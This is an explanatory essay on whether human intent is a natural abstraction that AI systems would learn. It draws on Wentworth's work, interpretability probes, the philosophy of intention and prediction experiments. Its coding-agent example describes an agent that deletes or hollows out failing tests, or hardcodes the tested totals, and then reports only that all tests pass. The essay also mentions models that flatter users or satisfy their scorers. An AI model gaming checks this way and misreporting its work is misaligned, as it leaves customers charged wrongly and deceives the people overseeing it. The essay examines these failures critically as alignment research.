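# Is human intent a natural abstraction that AI systems would reliably represent?

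## What is a natural abstraction, and why ask whether intent is one?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to build systems that do what people want. One idea in the field is to give a system a single general goal, "do what I mean", instead of a fixed list of aims. But "mean" has to be defined too. A designer might define it as "bring about the result I had in mind, and nothing I would object to", but then someone has to define "had in mind" and "would object to". Those definitions will rely on words like "want", "expect" and "reasonable", which are no easier to put into code. Listing the wants one by one doesn't solve the problem either. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on a podcast about alignment research, the independent researcher John Wentworth argues that the list of wants people leave unmentioned has no end. He imagines asking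 an AI how to make a new material with certain properties. The person asking also wants the AI not to turn the whole Earth into solar panels to power the work, but would hardly think to mention it.

People can usually communicate a concept without defining it, because the listener already has it. A child learns "apple" from one or two apples. Wentworth estimates that a learner with no prior concepts would need something like two to the power of a million labelled examples to find the right way of sorting one-megabyte pictures into apples and non-apples by elimination, because there are so many possible ways to sort them. So the child must already have a fairly short list of candidate concepts, and the word only has to pick one out. If an AI likewise already had the designer's concept of intent before receiving instructions, the designer could select that concept instead of defining it. Intent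 here means what the operator (the person or body giving the instructions) is trying to bring about, as distinct from the literal wording.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is, roughly, that different learners studying the same world end up with much the same high-level concepts. This gives a reason to think an AI might already have many human concepts. Whether intent is one of them is a separate and harder question.

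### The tree

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps what matters for predicting other things and drops the rest. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) uses a tree as an example. Someone with unlimited computing power could in principle simulate every molecule in the tree, but almost none of that detail matters to an observer across a field. The exact position of one molecule in the trunk affects the air beside it, which affects the air further out, but the air molecules in between add so much noise that nobody could detect the effect without also knowing what every other molecule was doing. A few facts about the tree, such as its height and location, can still be detected from across the field.

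The imaginary simulator doesn't need the concept "tree", since it can track every molecule. A brain or a neural network can't, so to predict anything at a distance it has to use a summary, and details that noise will erase waste space in that summary. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) suggests the same of any system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel, and includes a theorem on when two minds' summaries must be translatable into each other.

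A natural abstraction is one that a wide range of learners would arrive at because the world's structure favours it. By the test in *Alignment By Default*, it should summarise everything relevant to anything far away, and the summary should not change much with what one counts as "far away". Physics has some clean examples. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth describes balls bouncing around a box without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about where they started grows until nobody can say where a given ball is, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, and the gas laws use these quantities. Similarly, a gear has a vast number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation.

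Human concerns look much less tidy than gears because evolution put them together piecemeal, but Wentworth argues that an outside learner could still arrive at the same categories. He notes that evolution built trees too, and that a tree can be summarized simply from the outside even though its inside is "organic spaghetti code". He takes "human" to be a natural abstraction in the way "tree" is, and thinks people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, so a summary of humans would include their values. Based on this argument, he put the chance that predictive systems end up with a simple version of human values at about 70 percent.

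The analogy is weaker for intent than for values, and Wentworth was not writing about intent. Values are fairly stable features of a person, while the intent behind one instruction may last only a few hours. Intent also can't be seen the way a branching pattern can. It is a latent variable, a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains things people do observe. If someone puts the kettle on, opens the cupboard and sighs at an empty tin, supposing that the person wanted tea explains all three events. A learner could instead track these events with many smaller regularities and never form the concept of wanting. Its ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, would then contain no concept of intent for the designer to select.

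### What would count against the hypothesis

Wentworth calls the hypothesis an empirical claim, and in the 2021 project announcement he splits it into three parts that could fail separately.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. The proposed test is to run a detailed simulation of a realistic system and measure how much information reaches its distant parts. Finding that the distant parts depend on nearly everything would count against the claim. Few people would expect that result for gears and gases, since engineering depends on being able to ignore atoms, but it is a real possibility for intent. Abstractability would require some compact fact about a person that predicts what they will do next, which outcomes will satisfy them and what they will complain about. If every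 reaction depended on the whole of someone's mood, history and phrasing, no such fact would exist.

Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and speech. It would be false if the simulation yielded compact summaries that nobody recognised, but a few mismatches would not refute it. Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, raised the example of whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth allowed that human concepts can sometimes miss the natural boundary, but thought whales were a borderline case of two good categories. He would suspect that a word does not correspond to a natural abstraction if people kept confusing each other when they used it, because no two of them had quite the same concept. In daily life, people usually understand each other when they talk about "what she wanted". They misunderstand each other more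 when the person was undecided or wrong about her own wishes, and those are often the cases where an AI's guess would matter.

Convergence, the most disputed part of the hypothesis, is the claim that a wide variety of minds and machines learn and use approximately the same summaries. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* lists ways in which two learners might form different concepts. A system with a black-and-white camera will form no concept of blue, and someone who has never encountered a laptop will have no concept of one. Goals matter too. In the essay's example, two otherwise identical players can each flip the pixels of a six-by-six grid between black and white. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, while the other scores for a white rim and a black centre. With too little memory to treat each pixel separately, the first would probably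 form concepts of "top half" and "bottom half", and the second concepts of "rim" and "centre". If the hypothesis has to exclude all such cases by requiring similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the empty claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

A commenter on the essay accepts only some of this. The commenter agrees that learners need to face mostly the same environment, but argues that they can differ in their senses if they are capable enough. People can't see radio waves or infrared, for example, but still have the concepts. Learners can also differ in goals and constraints, and the commenter says that a failure to converge across such differences is one of the standard things that would falsify the hypothesis. This assumes the learners have fairly general abilities, since a narrow system may use only some of the available natural abstractions.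 The condition is reasonable, but it lets defenders blame nearly any counterexample on the narrowness of the system.

Another commenter puts both pixel players on the same board. Each now has to predict the other's moves, so each has a reason to learn the other's categories, even if they are useless for its own score. This is the version of the argument relevant to intent, because people's aims shape much of what happens around them, including what they write. A system that has to predict people therefore has a reason to model those aims, even if it shares none of them.

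*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) reports that most results from actual networks suggest some kind of convergence sometimes appears among models trained for a similar task, but that it is unclear how far this goes. Such models are much less varied than the "wide variety" in Wentworth's claim.

### What it means for a network to represent something

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The intermediate numbers, called activations, are the partial results of the computation. For a network to represent trees, its activations must at least contain a regular pattern that correlates with the presence of trees and that later layers can use.

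The pattern is rarely confined to one group of units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) repeats a finding from the 1980s that training by gradient descent (adjusting the network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors) tends to produce overlapping encodings, in which each unit helps represent many concepts. In one of its examples, a network had learned to judge whether two pairs of items had the same relation, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or differed in both. Researchers could not find the steps of the obvious algorithm in particular groups of units. They found the steps only after a change of coordinates, which re-described the activations in terms of mixtures of units.

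*How are linear representations learned* (2026) cites the recurring observation that high-level concepts behave approximately like directions in the space of a model's activations. This means that a simple weighted sum of the activations is often enough to detect a concept, because the total tends to be high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The paper also reports that in realistic settings, concepts are seldom separated as perfectly as simple theories predict.

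Researchers use such directions in two ways, probing and steering. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds the weights from labelled examples. If it then sorts new examples correctly, the information was in the activations. Steering adds some multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, and the researcher observes the effect on the output. If behaviour changes in the expected way, the model was using something along that direction, which a probe alone cannot show.

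A variant of probing can also find categories that nobody named in advance. *Asking without Telling* (2020) gave a classifier only a yes-or-no task and made it sort its inputs into unlabelled subclasses before answering. Using features from BERT and ELMo, two early language models, the classifier separated names of people from other names, and large numbers from small ones. Those models are tiny by present standards, and neither category is nearly as subtle as intent, so the result mainly illustrates what reading off a model's ontology could look like. Later work on linear directions has made such readings more systematic, though not exact.

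It also matters when in training a model learns a concept. Large language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. This stage rewards only accurate prediction. Later training uses far less data to shape behaviour, first with examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score from human raters, another model or an automatic check. In the hopeful scenario of Wentworth's *Alignment By Default*, the model learns the concept during pretraining, and later training only has to connect its behaviour to that concept. He also warns that the scores only approximate what people want, so a system may learn to satisfy the scoring process instead.

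### Four separate claims

People who say that an advanced AI "will understand what we mean" may be claiming any of the following, and often seem to claim all of them.

1. Intent exists in the structure of the world, as a compact fact about people that a learner could discover.
2. A particular AI represents it.
3. People can find that representation inside the AI.
4. The AI acts on it, in the sense that its behaviour aims at what the operator intends.

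The structure can exist without the AI representing it. The all-powerful simulator from the tree example would predict every word its human subjects uttered, and their intentions would be present in the simulation just as they are in the subjects' own atoms. But no part of the simulator would represent "what she wants". Someone would still have to specify which arrangements of particles count as a want, and Wentworth thinks this pointing, not the learning, is the hard part.

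A system may also represent a concept in a form we cannot read. Wentworth points out in the AXRP interview that a system could perform perfectly while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, with what looks like noise in between. He expects real training to avoid such schemes because it favours solutions that keep working when the data or the network's own numbers shift a little, and he expects those solutions to use natural abstractions. This conjecture about training is plausible, but it needs support separate from the claim that the concept exists.

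The widest gap is between representing someone's intent and trying to fulfill it. A con artist usually needs to understand what people want better than an honest shop assistant does, but uses that understanding against them. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns the concepts a system uses to describe the world, so it could hold for a system that works against people's intent. Steering experiments close only some of this gap. They can show that a model's output depends on its estimate of what the user wants, but that would also be true of a model that flatters its users.

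## What could "what the operator wants" refer to?

Suppose an engineer at an online shop tells a coding agent, an AI system that can write, run and change software on its own, to "get the failing tests to pass before Friday." Tests are small programs that check whether the rest of the software works as it should. Two are failing because the checkout page charges the wrong amount when a customer uses a discount code, and the shop plans to launch discount codes on Friday. A designer who wants the agent to do "what the engineer wants" could mean at least five different things.

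| Target | What would satisfy it here |
|---|---|
| The literal instruction | Any change after which no test fails, including deleting the two tests |
| What she meant by saying it | A repair to the checkout code that makes the two existing tests pass |
| The aim behind it | Discount codes that charge the right amount on Friday, whatever the tests happen to cover |
| What she would approve of | Anything that leads to a report she is pleased to read |
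| What she would want after informed reflection | Possibly something else altogether, such as a later launch or no discount codes |

Even if a deleted test does not count as "passed", the agent could keep both tests and rewrite them so that they check nothing.

A correct repair usually satisfies all five targets, and the differences between them show only when a correct repair is hard to find. For instance, the agent might add code that recognises the exact purchases used in the tests and returns the expected totals only for those. This satisfies the literal instruction, and it also wins her approval if the agent reports only that all tests now pass. But it isn't what she meant, and customers will still pay the wrong amount. Approval is nevertheless the easiest target to collect data on, because ratings given in training record it directly.

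### What she meant

The philosopher Paul Grice analysed what a speaker means in terms of what she intends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* starts from the simplest version, in which a speaker means something when she intends to produce an effect in her audience. If Anne says "I know where the keys are", she intends her listener to believe that she knows.

Intending an effect isn't enough. The engineer could secretly leave a page of failing test results open on a colleague's screen, hoping he will notice and fix them. She would be trying to make him believe that the tests failed, but she would not have told him so. Grice therefore added two conditions. The speaker must also intend the audience to recognise what she is trying to do, and she must intend this recognition to be part of the reason it works. Typing an instruction meets both conditions, but secretly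 leaving the page open meets neither.

This account helps explain how people can mean more than they say. When someone asks "Could you close the door?", the listener usually closes the door instead of answering "Yes", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out. Grice called what a listener works out in this way a conversational implicature. The engineer doesn't say "by repairing the code", but any colleague would work it out.

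Listeners usually manage this by guessing what the speaker is trying to do. The legal scholar Ryan Doerfler gives an example from American law in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (2017). The War Powers Resolution tells the President to end a use of armed force within sixty days unless, among other exceptions, Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, so on the most literal reading the exception would always apply. Doerfler observes that nobody reads the law this way, because Congress was plainly trying to stop presidents from using force without its approval.

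So an AI could hardly grasp what the engineer meant without grasping some of her aims, but the two are still different. Doerfler stresses that the context for interpreting words consists of information salient to both speaker and audience. If the engineer privately hopes that a successful launch will get her promoted, the promotion is one of her aims but not part of what she meant.

### Intention, desire and side effect

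"Intent" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future (she intends to launch on Friday), the intention with which someone acts (she types the message to get the tests fixed), and acting intentionally (she types it on purpose). The operator's intent, as defined earlier, is closest to the intention with which someone acts.

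The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew out such intentions by asking "Why?". The engineer wants the tests to pass so that the discounts work, she wants the discounts to work so that the shop can launch on Friday, and she wants the shop to launch so that it attracts customers. Each answer gives a further aim, so "the aim behind the instruction" is a chain of aims.

Anscombe also separated intending something from predicting it. *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (Thompson, 1998) summarises her example of a detective who follows a shopper and lists what is in the shopper's basket. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the detective corrects the list, but if it doesn't match the shopper's own list, the shopper changes what is in the basket. A system trained to predict the engineer is in the detective's position, since it has to revise its picture of her whenever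 she does something unexpected. An agent that carries out her intent has to use that picture as the shopper uses the shopping list, by changing the world to match the intentions in it.

Intentions also differ from desires. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions are typically parts of plans, which people use to coordinate their activities over time and with each other. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he says he might reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even though he knows he can't do both. Intending both would be irrational, because a useful plan must be one he could carry out if his beliefs were true. Bratman calls this demand strong consistency.

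People can also settle on one of several options they like equally. Suppose the engineer chose to launch on Friday but would have been just as happy with Monday. An agent that knew only how much she liked each date might treat them as interchangeable and move the launch to Monday, even though her colleagues had already planned around Friday.

What someone does on purpose doesn't always show what she intended, either. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target through skill, he has hit it intentionally. But he can't have intended to hit that target in particular. He was trying just as hard to hit the other, so he would have had to intend to hit both, which he knew was impossible.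 Similarly, the engineer might set two agents to work on rival repairs, knowing she can use only one.

Foreseen side effects are another case. The *Intention* entry adapts an example of Anscombe's in which a man is paid to pump water into a house, finds out that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping. On this view, he poisons the people inside intentionally, even though he neither intends nor desires to harm them. The legal philosopher Jeremy Bentham would have called the harm "obliquely" intentional. Experiments show that people's judgements about such cases also depend on whether the side effect is good or bad.

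Suppose the engineer knows that a correct repair will probably slow the checkout page a little, and accepts this. She would be pleased if the agent found a repair that avoided the delay. An agent that counted everything she knowingly brought about as something she wanted might work to keep the page slow.

### Cases she never considered, conflicts and mistakes

Now suppose the quickest repair uses a free software library whose licence would require the shop to publish its own code. The engineer has never thought about this library, but if she already plans to keep the shop's code private, that plan rules it out. In this way, a web of plans can settle many questions she has never considered.

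Other questions may have no answer in her plans. For example, the repair might change the message customers see when a code has expired. Doerfler cites the legal scholar Max Radin, who argued in 1930 that several hundred legislators would almost never have the same particular situations in mind when they passed a general rule. That problem doesn't arise with a single engineer, but she may have had no particular situation in mind.

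Purpose can help fill such gaps. Doerfler describes how American courts read "dangerous weapon" differently under different laws. One court held that a starter pistol that could not fire a projectile did not count under a law about boarding aircraft, while another held that a car can count under a law on assaulting federal officers if someone uses it as a weapon. An agent could likewise ask whether a change serves the purpose of the repair, but that purpose, charging the right amount, doesn't settle how to word a message.

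The agent could also ask her. *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, an online essay (DWIM stands for "do what I mean"), proposes that an AI infer what a person means and check with them when the likely consequences pass a threshold the person has set, or when it has conflicting models of what they might mean. This is a sensible policy, but her answer may not reveal a want she already had. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If that is right, asking the engineer about the message may prompt her to form a view for the first time, and the wording of the question may influence that view.

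Conflicting wishes raise a similar difficulty. Say the engineer wants both a Friday launch and a thorough repair. If she knows she can't have both and has decided between them, the agent can tell from her intention which to give up. But she may think a thorough repair takes a day when it takes a week. She can then intend both without being irrational, because they are consistent given what she believes, and her plan may not settle which to give up.

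The engineer may have no underlying rate of exchange between days of delay and quality of repair. Tan and colleagues doubt that people always have one. The usual reward functions assume complete preferences, meaning that a person can rank any two outcomes, but they point out that some of a person's values may not be measurable on one scale. They suggest that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good human assistant would presumably tell the engineer about the conflict as soon as they noticed it. That seems right, but it is based on a view of what assistants owe people, and the engineer may not have had any view on the matter.

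When the engineer has a mistaken belief, what she means can differ from what she aims for. Suppose one of the two tests is wrong because somebody wrote it for an old rounding rule. She meant that both tests should pass, but the agent could only make them pass by having the checkout page charge the wrong amount. Her aim is still for customers to pay the right amount. The *Intention* entry discusses someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route and has taken a wrong turn. It is hard to explain what he is doing without saying that he still intends to take the shortest route, even though he no longer can. By the same reasoning, an agent that served the engineer's aim would correct the test and tell her.

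Correcting that belief leaves her aim unchanged, but correcting others might change it. If discount codes will lose the shop money and she doesn't know it, telling her might lead her to cancel the launch. It is hard to say whether telling her would help her get what she wanted or change what she wants.

"What she would want after informed reflection" therefore leaves someone to decide how much she learns, in what order, how long she thinks about it and who explains it to her. If the AI does the explaining, it could change the answer. The essay on "do what I mean" takes this as a reason to let people work out what they want for themselves. Its author worries that an AI left to infer people's real values could settle on something terrible, because people don't know what they want.

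### When the operator is a company or committee

Many operators are organisations, and legal scholars have long argued over whether legislatures, one kind of organisation, have intentions at all. The title of a 1992 article by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'", became the sceptics' slogan. The legal scholar David Tan argues for the opposite view in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* (2024), where he quotes Shepsle as calling legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression".

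Doerfler describes one of Shepsle's arguments, which concerns voting. Suppose three managers at the shop have to choose between launching on Friday, delaying, and cancelling. They rank the options as follows.

- Manager A: launch, delay, cancel
- Manager B: delay, cancel, launch
- Manager C: cancel, launch, delay

Two of the three committee members prefer launching to delaying, two prefer delaying to cancelling, and two prefer cancelling to launching. Whichever option they choose, a majority prefers another. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the order of voting decides the result. If they first vote between launching and delaying, they end up cancelling, but if they first vote between delaying and cancelling, they end up launching. The outcome reflects who set the agenda at least as much as what the committee wanted.

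Voters can also support the same proposal for opposite reasons. Doerfler imagines one legislator backing a policy because she thinks it will work, and another backing it because she thinks it will fail but look good. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds that several otherwise opposed schools of legal interpretation agree that Congress has no subjective intention on the difficult issues that usually reach court. These issues resemble the cases the engineer never considered, with the added problem that many people are involved.

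David Tan replies that a legislature's intent can simply be whatever a large enough share of its members intended. He argues that elections and court decisions also add up individual choices, so an objection based on voting cycles would count against them too. In his example, a small team presents a slogan and a strategy to a marketing committee, which votes for the slogan. It seems natural to say that the committee intended the team's strategy. But Tan also reports a difficulty with adding up attitudes. If most lecturers at a law school prefer black to other colours, it would be odd to say that the law school prefers black.

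Doerfler thinks both sides focus too much on adding up individual attitudes. Two strangers may each intend to walk through the same park at the same time, but they are not taking a walk together. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its staff have never heard of, because they have left legal strategy to its chief lawyer. Congress does not delegate the meaning of its laws in a comparable way, so Doerfler concludes that it has few intentions beyond enacting the text. He recommends that courts treat legislative intent as a useful fiction and ask what an imaginary single author of the text would have intended.

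Other scholars think a legislature can have intentions of its own. Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, treat it as an agent whose procedures and existing commitments give it a point of view that may differ from its members' views. *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* (2025) objects that legislatures are not complex enough to hold such intentions. Flanagan, in *Collective Mental Action* (2025), describes scepticism as the dominant view among legal philosophers and political scientists, but proposes that a legislature can form a collective "will", which requires less coherence than an intention.

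For the coding agent, Doerfler's point about delegation seems the most useful. If the shop has put the engineer in charge of the checkout code, her intentions about the code can count as the shop's. But the shop may not have authorised her to accept licences that require it to publish its software, in which case even her clear intention to accept one wouldn't count as the shop's. If the three managers have only voted for "a launch on Friday", they may share no intention beyond those words.

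### Which targets are facts about her?

The literal instruction depends on the operator's words and the conventions of English, so it is not a state of her mind. What she meant and what she is aiming for are both states of her mind. They are definite in the cases that her thoughts and plans cover and may be indefinite elsewhere. Identifying her aim also requires choosing how far to follow her chain of goals. An agent that serves "discount codes that work" has a fairly narrow job, while one that serves "attract customers" might decide to redesign the shop.

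"What the operator wants" could refer to what she would approve of, meaning how she would react to a report. That is definite only once someone specifies which report she reads and how long she has to study it. It could also refer to what she would want after reflection, which requires many more choices of this kind. If the operator is a committee, its intent depends on a rule about whose intentions count.

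We therefore have to ask separately whether each target is a natural abstraction. Her meaning and her nearer aims affect what happens, including what she checks on Friday and what she complains about, so keeping track of them can help a system predict her. Her informed reflection may never take place, in which case it has no effects to predict, although the values that would shape it can have effects. Her approval affects every rating she gives, so an argument that a learner will form a concept of her aim may apply just as well to a concept of what pleases her.

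## Why would a system trained to predict come to represent intent?

The main argument that a predictor will come to represent intent has three premises. First, people produce much of the data that AI systems learn from, usually while trying to get something done. Someone who writes a recipe wants readers to be able to cook the dish, and someone who writes a complaint often wants a refund. Second, a person's aim predicts much of what they do next. Third, a learner with limited capacity does better to keep one variable for the aim than to store separately each pattern in behaviour that the aim explains. If all three hold, training for accurate prediction should push a system towards representing what people are trying to do, even without labels for those aims.

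### One aim, several turns

Suppose a man phones a bakery and asks whether it can make a birthday cake without nuts by Saturday. The baker says yes. The man asks whether the kitchen uses nuts in anything else. It does, so he asks whether they could scrub the mixer and bake his cake first that day. When the baker says she still can't promise there will be no traces of nuts, he thanks her and asks whether she knows a nut-free bakery nearby.

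His first question could mean that he dislikes nuts or that he is buying the cake for a child with an allergy. His question about the kitchen makes the allergy much more likely, and that guess predicts the rest of the call. Someone who disliked the taste would hardly care about the mixer, and wouldn't give up the cake over traces of nuts.

Guessing the caller's aim can greatly reduce how many numbers are needed to predict the rest of the call. Suppose there are ten later moves in such a call, each of which the caller either makes or doesn't. A full table of how likely every combination is needs 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 numbers. If there are only two possible aims, and the moves are independent of one another once the aim is fixed, 21 numbers are enough: one for how common the first aim is, and ten for each aim, giving the probability of each move. Every extra move roughly doubles the table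 but adds only two numbers to the model with aims.

However, a learner could store how often the caller makes each move and how each pair of moves goes together. This takes 55 numbers and might predict the calls nearly as well, so the learner need not develop a variable for the aim. The argument that it would develop one is stronger when the same aim governs a long stretch of behaviour, and when the learner can reuse the idea of an aim elsewhere. A system that learns from phone calls, emails, novels and court records can use that idea in all of them, while facts about cake orders and mixers are useful only in bakeries.

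### Wentworth's estimate

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* applies the argument to values, which govern far more behaviour than one phone call. The all-powerful simulator from the tree example would contain people's values, but nothing would specify which features of the simulation they are. Wentworth calls this missing specification the "embedding". He concludes that predictive power alone is not enough to define human values, because a perfect predictor could have an embedding too complicated for anyone to write down.

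Networks trained only to predict seem to have simple embeddings of many everyday things. Wentworth notes that "tree" can correspond to one neuron, or to one direction in the activations of a few neurons. Since this happens across various architectures and datasets, he doubts that it depends on a peculiarity of any one of them. He attributes it to "tree" being a natural abstraction.

His 70 percent estimate for human values reflects two main doubts. The larger one was about how to treat properties of natural abstractions, since values are a property of humans, not objects themselves. He also thought natural abstraction might be the wrong way to look at the matter. Even if it was, he thought networks were reasonably likely to have a simple embedding of human values, because they have simple embeddings of so many other complicated things.

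Wentworth has since said that nearly everyone he spoke to misread the claim. He explained that the 70 percent was for the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim that the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He now gives this at least 85 percent. He is less sure that "human values" are a natural abstraction, because values vary between cultures much more than the category "tree" does. The misreading is understandable, since the 2020 essay mentions an embedding of human values.

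Neither figure is an estimate for intent, but the distinction between them is useful because most instructions are about the kind of thing Wentworth is confident about, such as a cake, a mixer or a checkout page. An AI that shares those concepts has most of what it needs to describe what an operator wants. It also needs the concept of wanting, which relates a particular person to a particular outcome. The objection about cultures seems weaker for this concept. What people want differs greatly from place to place, but people everywhere presumably ask for things and are disappointed when they get something else.

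Intent is also narrower than values, so an AI can understand that the caller wants a cake that won't make a child ill without knowing what he thinks about justice. But the intent behind one call is short-lived, so keeping track of it helps the learner less. The general idea that speakers have aims is a better candidate for a natural abstraction than any one person's intent, because it can be reused in every conversation with a different aim filled in each time.

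A system trained on language may come to represent intent even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay noted that people use the phrase "human values" all the time, so a model of their language will form some concept of human values. The reviewer expected this concept to be a mess of contradictions, and would not want to live with an AI that maximised it. People are probably more consistent when they talk about what someone meant, because the speaker is often there to correct a wrong guess. The reviewer also lists "I am trying to do what my programmer wants me to try to do" among the abstract concepts that safety research should exploit.

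### Dennett's Martians

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had earlier used a similar contrast to explain what beliefs and desires are. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then expects it to act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett imagines Martians who don't need to do this because they can calculate the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They could predict exactly how his fingers would move as he phoned in an order for shares. But if they saw only those movements, they would miss that countless other movements, or another broker, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

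Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing it bit by bit, even if the description gets some details wrong. By this test, the caller's aim is a real pattern because it summarises much of the call in a few words.

If Dennett is right, the prediction argument is less surprising, because wanting something means being predictable in a certain way. But his test doesn't guarantee that two learners will find the same pattern. He accepts that two observers may describe the same person differently, with each description accurate in some places and wrong in others, and that there may be no further fact about which is right.

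The intentional stance also works for things that have no intentions in the ordinary sense. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes how biologists talk about the bacterium *E. coli* as if it had goals. It keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Saying that it is looking for sugar predicts well where the bacteria in a tray will end up, although Wentworth says biologists have no method for deriving the goal from the chemistry. A variable for goals therefore helps predict many kinds of things, which makes a learner more likely to develop one. But a variable broad enough to cover bacteria may not distinguish what a speaker meant from the speaker's further aims.

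### The writer behind the text

Language models are the most obvious case for this argument, because they learn to predict text and people write most of it. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers, partially and approximately, the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and that these inferences then affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what they write.

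Andreas describes text production as three steps. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes words to carry it out. The model is trained only on the words, but the earlier steps explain why some words go together. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few writers believe this, so general knowledge about root vegetables won't help much. To continue plausibly, the model has to estimate what else someone who believes it would say.

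Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements (A), some believe another (B), and some believe both, including the contradictions between them. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author, with no label for the author's type. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear probe on its activations partway through an article could identify the author's type with 98 percent accuracy. When he started the network from its average internal state for A-type articles, 89 percent of what it generated was A-type. Yet the network's output as a whole was inconsistent, since its articles contradicted each other as the encyclopedia's did.

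This shows that a learner can recover a hidden fact about an author from text alone, but the encyclopedia makes the task easy because it has only three types of author, and type is the only thing that connects the statements in an article. Human aims are far more varied, and the sentences in a real document are also connected by other things, such as topic, genre and grammar.

Andreas's evidence from real text includes a 2017 experiment in which other researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and it predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92 percent accuracy. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas counts this as representing part of a reviewer's intention, namely the attitude they mean to express.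 But that attitude also reflects whether the reviewer was pleased, so the neuron may be closer to a concept of approval than to a concept of what the customer wanted from the product. Of the two, approval is much easier to learn from reviews.

Andreas says his experiments reveal only "narrow slices" of beliefs, desires and intentions that are useful for particular tasks. He also warns that hidden variables are hard to learn without labels. Research on learning grammar from raw text has often produced the wrong hidden structure, and even a few dozen labelled examples greatly improved the results. Some of the practical limits he mentions have since eased. For instance, current models can take in far more text at once than the few thousand words or word fragments possible then, but a larger model can still learn the wrong hidden variable.

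### A good predictor without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict accurately also learns the right concepts. They used planetary motion, where physicists know what those concepts are. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict where each planet in a simulated solar system would be next. The training data was 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun, or about 20 billion tokens (the units the model reads). The model had 109 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have, but on solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

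Newton's laws explain those orbits by the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. To test whether the model relied on these quantities, the researchers briefly trained copies of it on 100 small datasets, each containing 100 examples of a simple function of the quantities. If the model relied on them, the copies should give similar answers for new orbits with similar masses, positions and velocities. Instead, they often gave similar answers for orbits that differed greatly in these quantities and different answers for orbits that were almost the same.

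The researchers also trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three left out distance altogether. A much simpler method that worked directly from the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so it was possible to pass the test.

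Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it could hardly work out distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave their model coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from its own errors.

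Even then, what the model learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, it represented the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force only partially. With just the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The model that used ellipses made better long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding the mechanism behind some data. Their version was also easier than the original, because the sun's mass never changed, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

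### Does the orbit result carry over to intent?

The experiments give us reason not to infer that a system has our concept of intent just because it predicts people well. But they don't show that predictors avoid compact concepts. The ellipse is a compact concept, and it stays the same as the planet moves, while the force keeps changing. Wentworth's theory suggests that a predictor would keep track of the ellipse. An aim is more like the ellipse than the force, since the caller's concern about the allergy lasts for the whole conversation and influences every turn.

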